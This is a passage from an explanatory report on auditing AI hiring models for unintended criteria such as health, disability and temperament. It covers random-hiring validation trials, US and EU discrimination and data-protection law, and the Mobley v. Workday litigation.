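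Hiding the scores is not enough by itself. Sackett and colleagues describe the US Employment Service's many studies of a general aptitude test. In some of them, its offices tested applicants without giving employers the results, but employers still chose whom to hire on other grounds. In the skill-and-stamina example, the firm would hire the same 300 people and the auditor would find the same misleading correlation of −0.5. If the firm instead hired 100 of the 400 applicants at random, it would get about 25 from each of the four groups, and stamina would have no relationship with skill.

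Testing the trait by hiring at random takes many hires. Suppose the trait's true correlation with performance is 0.21, which unreliable ratings reduce to 0.16. The firm would need about 290 random hires for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. With 50, the chance is only about 20%, so failing to detect a correlation would be poor evidence that the trait is irrelevant. A firm that could fill 20 jobs a year at random would need more than 14 years to make 290 hires.

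Hiring at random for the trial also means the firm misses some good workers if the score is valid. If the score's validity is 0.21, random hires perform on average 0.37 standard deviations worse than applicants in the top tenth of scores. If a standard deviation of performance is worth $10,000 a year, 290 random hires would cost the firm about $1.1 million for each year they stay. If the score doesn't predict performance, hiring at random doesn't lower it. Employers should not run the trial for jobs where a poor worker could injure someone, such as flying aircraft.

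A vendor could pool random hires from several clients with the same job, so that each client needs fewer, provided they all measure performance the same way. A single employer could randomise only among applicants close to the cut-off, who probably differ little in expected performance. But this brings back range restriction, because everyone in the trial has nearly the same score. Such a trial would help mainly with a trait that still varies widely among those applicants.

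## What discrimination law reaches

American employers can usually reject an applicant for a bad reason, because discrimination laws are exceptions to their general freedom to hire and dismiss as they please. If an auditor finds that a model selects on stamina for a job that doesn't need it, the criterion is poor but not necessarily unlawful.

Discrimination law generally does not protect temperament. Neither US federal law nor EU discrimination law, for example, forbids employers from preferring extraverts. The law protects health mainly through rules on disability, pregnancy and genetic information, so a person who tires easily but has no disability may not be protected. Whether an employer may lawfully select for an unprotected trait therefore often depends on whether that trait is a proxy for a protected one.

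### When a proxy is useful because of what it reveals

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) treat proxy discrimination as one kind of disparate impact. To qualify, a neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group and be useful at least partly because it has that effect. The second condition is met if someone intends the harm. It is also met without intent if the protected trait predicts what the firm wants and no permitted data capture that information more directly.

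Their main example is a life insurer that uses a model to charge members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts insurance claims because it reveals genetic risk, since members are relatively likely to have these cancers in the family. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic information. It probably isn't a proxy for race in this sense, even though Black customers pay more, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that already included each customer's race.

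An auditor can run the same check on a hiring model. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 60 of the 100 ill applicants and 90 of the 900 healthy ones had a long employment gap. Suppose that the firm wants people who will stay for two years, and that 60% of the ill applicants and 80% of the healthy ones would stay, whether or not they had a gap.

| | Applicants | Would stay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
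| Long gap | 150 | 108 | 72% |
| No long gap | 850 | 672 | 79% |

A model without health data will learn to penalise gaps in employment. But when the auditor compares ill applicants only with each other, and healthy applicants only with each other, a gap does not predict early departure, so it is useful to the model only because it indicates illness. If the illness is a disability, Prince and Schwarcz would call this proxy discrimination. If gaps predicted early departure equally well within each group, they would call any harm to ill applicants ordinary disparate impact.

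Prince and Schwarcz also make the much stronger claim that proxy discrimination is virtually inevitable when the law withholds a "directly predictive" trait from a model, and that removing the obvious proxies only leads the model to less obvious ones. The Facebook advertising experiment supports this claim, since removing gender from the matching tool barely changed the share of women it found. But the claim holds only under conditions that matching models don't always meet.

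Prince and Schwarcz's theory of "rational" discrimination requires the trait to predict the target variable, and they specify in a footnote that the training data must be correctly labelled and collected. Health predicts remaining in a job, as the Danish electricians showed. In other cases, such as that of the analyst marked down for medical absences, illness predicts only a faulty label, so the theory doesn't quite fit, although the applicant's score drops by the same amount.

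There must also be no better data that the model is permitted to use. If illness shortens employment only because it keeps some people from working nights, and applicants report whether they can work nights, the model can use their answers instead of a proxy for health. Prince and Schwarcz expect richer data to reduce stereotyping in cases like this.

The model also needs enough data. Detecting a weak trace of temperament in people's writing can take thousands of incumbents, and some matching models are trained on fewer than 100. The claim of near-inevitability is persuasive for a large employer with hours of recorded games and interviews, but weak for a model built on a few dozen resumes, which is more likely to pick up chance patterns in the sample.

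### Direct discrimination in European law

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse on grounds of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination has almost no defence, and it doesn't require intent. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues argue in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that a model can discriminate directly even if nobody gave it the protected characteristic.

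Weerts and colleagues start from *Dekker*, a 1990 case about a Dutch employer that refused to hire a pregnant woman. The EU's Court of Justice regarded pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex, so the refusal was direct sex discrimination. From this they derive a two-part test. The model must contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic (proxy capacity), and it must apply that criterion in a way that leaves someone worse off (proxy use).

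The usual statistics can miss the case the test came from. In the earlier pregnancy example, 5% of female applicants are pregnant and the model rejects all of them. The impact ratio by sex is 0.95. If half the applicants are women, the association between pregnancy and sex is about 0.02 on the entropy measure that Datta and colleagues use, because knowing that an applicant is a woman reveals little about whether she is pregnant. An auditor would clear the model on either figure. The legally important number is the protected group's share of the people the criterion excludes, which is 100% here. A search for pockets in the data, like Sharma's, looks for this kind of concentration.

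Illness is harder to fit into the test. In *HK Danmark* (2013), the Court of Justice considered a Danish rule that let employers give shorter notice to staff who had been off sick for 120 days in a year. The court held that the rule didn't discriminate directly, because it treated disabled and non-disabled absentees alike, though it could discriminate indirectly. An employment gap can have even more causes unrelated to disability than sick leave does, so it would probably fail the "inextricable link" requirement too. A blank cursor record that only screen-reader users produce would come much closer to meeting it.

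Weerts and colleagues offer the test for finding the clearest cases, and warn against using it to declare a model free of direct discrimination. The court has applied the inextricable link concept intuitively and sometimes inconsistently. Weerts and colleagues also leave aside subjective discrimination, in which a protected characteristic influences a decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. It could matter for matching models because their target variables often come from managers' judgments, but the case law contains no clear test for it that could be applied to software.

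### Groups that the law doesn't name

Both of these theories apply only where a protected characteristic is involved. Sandra Wachter's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) is about people whom an algorithm groups by something else, such as dog ownership or a pattern of behaviour that has no name in ordinary language. Wachter finds that such groups don't resemble the ones that European and North American law protects, but argues that they deserve protection anyway. One traditional reason for protecting a trait such as race is that people can't change it. An applicant who doesn't know that a model penalises slow scrolling can't change how they scroll to avoid the penalty, so the criterion is in practice immutable.

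Wachter's argument fits unintended criteria better than anything in existing discrimination law, since it would cover file formats and exclamation marks. It may also be too broad, because the job candidate whose interviewer disliked Yankees fans didn't know the criterion beforehand either, and discrimination law has never protected him. A defender of Wachter could answer that one interviewer affects a few candidates, while a vendor's model may apply the same quirk at hundreds of firms. That difference in scale is a good reason for new legislation, but a court would have trouble finding a basis for it in the present statutes.

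A model that selects calm applicants is probably lawful on Prince and Schwarcz's account, unless calmness is useful because it screens out, say, people with depression. The model also passes Weerts and colleagues' test, because calmness isn't inextricably linked to any protected characteristic. Under Wachter's theory, the model would be objectionable if applicants had no way to discover or meet the criterion. Prince and Schwarcz's account applies more readily to selection for health, which often does predict attendance and length of service. One of their proposed reforms would also cover temperament, by forbidding selection on any factor that a regulator hasn't approved.

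### Criteria that screen out disabled applicants

One rule in the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies well to matching models. An employer may not use a test or other selection criterion that screens out, or tends to screen out, a disabled individual or a class of disabled people, unless it shows the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This defence also fails if a reasonable accommodation, such as extra time, would let the person do the job.

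Because the rule mentions a single individual, an applicant doesn't need to show a bad impact ratio for disabled people as a whole. The earlier model rejected all 200 applicants with a hand tremor. Although the ratio for everyone who reported a disability was 0.90, those 200 could still argue that the game screened them out. They also don't have to prove that anyone meant to exclude them. The employer has to justify the criterion, which makes evidence about job performance important.

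The main limit is the definition of disability. It covers a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as sleeping, concentrating or working. Congress broadened the definition in 2008, and many chronic illnesses now qualify. Being unfit or a light sleeper usually doesn't qualify. An auditor who finds that a model rewards quick reactions therefore has to show that it penalizes people whose impairments slow them, not just slow people in general.

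Pregnancy has a different legal basis, since Title VII treats it as part of sex. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids employers to discriminate on genetic information, including family medical history, but it expressly rules out claims based on disparate impact. If a hiring model used the Facebook group in Prince and Schwarcz's example without anyone intending it, an applicant would therefore have to show that the employer had used genetic information, and couldn't rely on the unequal results alone.

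### When a personality test is a medical examination

The ADA also forbids employers to require a medical examination, or to ask about disabilities, before making a conditional job offer. Unlike the rule on screening out, this ban depends on the kind of test the employer uses. Several federal appeals courts have allowed people without a disability to sue under it.

The leading case on personality tests is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, which the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin decided in 2005. Rent-A-Center made employees who wanted promotion take tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). Clinicians use the MMPI to help diagnose mental illness, and its scales cover depression, paranoia and mania. The company argued that it had used a vocational scoring method and was interested only in personality. The court held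 that the MMPI was a medical examination regardless of how the company scored it, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and probably kept people with such illnesses from promotion.

The court relied on EEOC guidance, which distinguishes tests designed to reveal a mental disorder from tests of honesty, tastes and habits, which are permitted. An ordinary Big Five questionnaire will usually be permitted, but items on low mood and anxiety are less clearly so.

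A matching model complicates the distinction because nobody designs it to reveal anything in particular. A reaction-time game might come from a clinical test of attention, and the model might learn to reward whatever separates healthy players from ill ones. *Karraker* emphasizes both a test's design and its effect. On design, the game's origin would help an applicant, while the developer's ignorance of what the model rewards would help the employer. On effect, the applicant has the better argument. An auditor can help by tracing where each exercise came from and testing volunteers with and without the relevant diagnosis.

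The American Civil Liberties Union and its Northern California affiliate raised a similar issue in a complaint to California's Civil Rights Department on October 6, 2026 (summarised in ACLU, 2026). The complaint concerns Emotify, an assessment that Criteria Corporation markets as a measure of emotional intelligence. Emotify asks applicants to match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The complaint alleges that the assessment closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions, so it probably counts as a medical examination or a disability-related inquiry under both the ADA and California law, and that it may screen out qualified autistic people.

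These are allegations, and the department has only been asked to investigate them. The medical-examination claim is weaker than the one in *Karraker*, because Rent-A-Center used questions from a clinical instrument, whereas the ACLU alleges that this test resembles one. The claim about screening out needs separate evidence. The ACLU's announcement gives no scores for autistic and non-autistic applicants, and a study comparing the two groups would do more to settle that claim than arguments about the test's resemblance to a clinical instrument.

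The ACLU had earlier filed federal complaints about assessments sold by Aon. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, the allegation was that a biracial autistic applicant faced disability and racial discrimination after an employer required two of the assessments, ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge.

### The June 2026 opinion on disparate impact

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII, which covers sex and race, has three steps. The applicant first shows that a particular employment practice causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would do less harm. The federal government's position on these claims has changed.

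On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate-impact claims are unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The office says the law should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

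The office therefore sets three limits:

- Courts should presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. Only arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job should create liability.
- The applicant must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The applicant must identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well, including on cost.

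The opinion is especially critical of the validation rules in the EEOC's guidelines. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study showing that a test predicts performance, and concludes that employers shouldn't have to meet them. On this view, employers would hardly ever need the kind of evidence the random-hiring trial could provide.

There is a serious case for the opinion, since almost every hiring practice has some unequal effect and the Supreme Court has warned that liability based only on statistics could encourage quotas. But the first limit is difficult to reconcile with the statute. In 1991, Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, overriding a Supreme Court decision that had left the burden of persuasion with the applicant. The opinion also lists high-school graduation as presumptively job-related, although a high-school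 education was one of the requirements the Court rejected in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case that established disparate-impact claims.

For unintended criteria, the dispute over intent matters most. Nobody chose these criteria, so a law used only to uncover hidden intent will usually miss them. Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows defends disparate-impact law on roughly these grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and that the question under the Civil Rights Act is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows was replying to the administration's wider campaign against disparate-impact liability, which began before the opinion.

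The opinion guides federal agencies, but it doesn't bind courts and can't repeal a statute or overrule *Griggs*. Applicants can still sue under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC. Judges may find the reasoning persuasive, particularly since it draws on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed a similar results-based test in voting law. Until a court adopts that reasoning, an employer that relies on the opinion against a private plaintiff takes a risk.

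Some audit evidence would be useful under either reading. In the earlier score s = T + 2K, T is freedom from fatigue, and only the skill K affects performance. If fatigue is more common among women, an auditor can show that T causes part of the gap between men and women. Removing T also makes the score a better predictor of performance, so the auditor has found an alternative that serves the employer better. This alternative satisfies the office's third limit only if changing the model costs little.

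The opinion creates a different problem for vendors that adjust models to equalise results by race, because it treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Vendors might face that accusation if they search for models that satisfy the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics did. Removing a proxy for illness carries no equivalent risk under the ADA, which does not allow non-disabled people to bring claims for reverse discrimination.

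The opinion covers only Title VII. It doesn't address the ADA's rule on criteria that screen out people with disabilities, and a footnote leaves aside age discrimination. Selection based on health is therefore one of the areas it affects least.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A major American lawsuit over hiring software is still undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and that every application failed, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

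The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* allege that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing workforces, which would make it a matching model. Workday disputes the allegation. The court's 2025 order describes two products. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and from the applicant's materials, then reports how well they fit, from "strong" to "low". On that description, it compares applicants with the posting rather than with existing employees. The plaintiffs allege that the other product, Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and recommend them less often. An auditor would need the training data and the target variable to check either description.

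Mobley's own experience is weak evidence by itself. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about four in 10,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. With so many applicants, that would be a lot of people, and many have worse than average chances for ordinary reasons. The plaintiffs also point to rejections within hours, which may indicate automation but don't show what criterion it used.

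They also argue that the mention of Morehouse College on Mobley's resume could have revealed his race. It could have, but an auditor would still have to find out whether it raised or lowered his score. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, language models favoured Morehouse alumni.

On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that Workday's software violates the ADA by screening out people based on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Lin also held that Workday could be liable under California law for screening people who live outside the state. Workday says the claims are false, that its technology considers only job qualifications, and that it doesn't make hiring decisions. The ruling on the ADA claim means that the alleged screening could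 be illegal if it occurred. The plaintiffs still have to show that employment gaps affected scores and that disabled applicants were disadvantaged as a result.

The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into, for applicants aged 40 or over. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the court looks more closely at the group after the parties have exchanged evidence, when the defendant typically asks the court to break it up. In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

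The plaintiffs asked on September 14, 2026 to bring the wider case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments in the two filings:

- There is no evidence that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people.
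- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- Each customer chooses whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and its own staff decide whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

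These are one side's claims, and the court hasn't ruled on them. If the second is accurate, the plaintiffs' evidence has a serious gap, though perhaps one they could fix. An auditor could ask a sample of applicants for their ages, or estimate them from graduation years and calculate bounds on the disparity. The 15,000 members can't provide a comparison with younger applicants, because all of them say they are 40 or over.

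Workday's last argument is weaker than it seems, because people who got the job have little reason to join a lawsuit about not getting it. Members' declarations will therefore describe rejection or silence whether or not the software discriminates. A better test would be whether, among all applicants, older people did worse relative to younger ones at the 112 employers than at the others. Even then, employers that enable the features may differ in other ways, such as size or industry. The hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027.

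### European rules on hiring software and health data

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even if no applicant brings a discrimination claim. It classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so developers must manage risks, provide for human oversight, and examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act also lets them process sensitive data, including health data, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could provide the disability labels that the pymetrics test group lacked. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as December 2, 2027, so the start date may have changed.

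Since February 2, 2025, a separate ban has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend this to recruitment. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, but the Act's preamble does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. A video tool that marks applicants down for seeming sad is therefore probably illegal, but this ban does not cover marking them down for seeming tired. It probably does not cover Emotify either, because the applicant interprets other people's expressions. It is less clear whether the ban applies when a matching model scores applicants higher for certain facial movements that nobody has labelled as an emotion.

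Data protection law may cover what the emotion ban omits. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the Court of Justice has interpreted the category broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. Under that approach, response times that reveal an illness might also be health data. But a sufficiently capable program can infer something about health from nearly any data. The court hasn't decided whether a hiring model processes health data when it uses a proxy for health that neither the employer nor the vendor knows about, though they would find it harder to claim ignorance after an audit found the proxy.

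The regulation also restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A vendor whose score largely determines whom an employer interviews could also be making such a decision, even if a recruiter gives the final approval.

### Matching the trait to the law and the evidence

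The table lists the main possibilities for an auditor who has found an unintended criterion. The proof column gives only the central issue in each kind of claim.

| Trait | Legal hook | Proof needed | Audit method that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability, including many chronic illnesses | ADA rule on screening out; EU disability discrimination law | The criterion tends to screen out disabled people; the employer then has to justify it | Paired applications, edited game records or a confidential survey; a validity study for the justification |
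| A health condition that a test reveals before an offer | ADA ban on medical examinations | The test is designed to reveal an impairment, or works like one that is | Tracing the test's clinical origins; comparing volunteers with and without a diagnosis |
| Poor health short of a disability | Usually none in US federal discrimination law; EU data protection law | The inputs reveal health | Measuring proxy capacity with volunteers' health data |
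| Pregnancy | Title VII; EU ban on direct sex discrimination | The model treats applicants worse because of pregnancy | Paired applications; a search for inputs that single out pregnant applicants |
| Genetic information | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | The employer used genetic information; unequal results aren't enough | Proxy analysis, together with contracts and emails |
| Age of 40 or over | US Age Discrimination in Employment Act | A specific practice causes worse results for older applicants | Comparing scores by recorded or estimated age; paired applications |
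| Sex or race | Title VII; EU discrimination law | A specific practice causes the disparity; in the US, a better alternative if the employer justifies the practice | Impact ratios, a search for proxies, and retraining the model without them |
| Temperament | None, unless it stands in for a protected trait | A link between the temperament and a protected trait, and its effect on scores | Proxy analysis using personality and health questionnaires |
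| File format, writing tool or a pattern with no name | Generally none, though Wachter argues for protection | A link to a protected trait under present law | A search for unnamed criteria, then a comparison by protected group |
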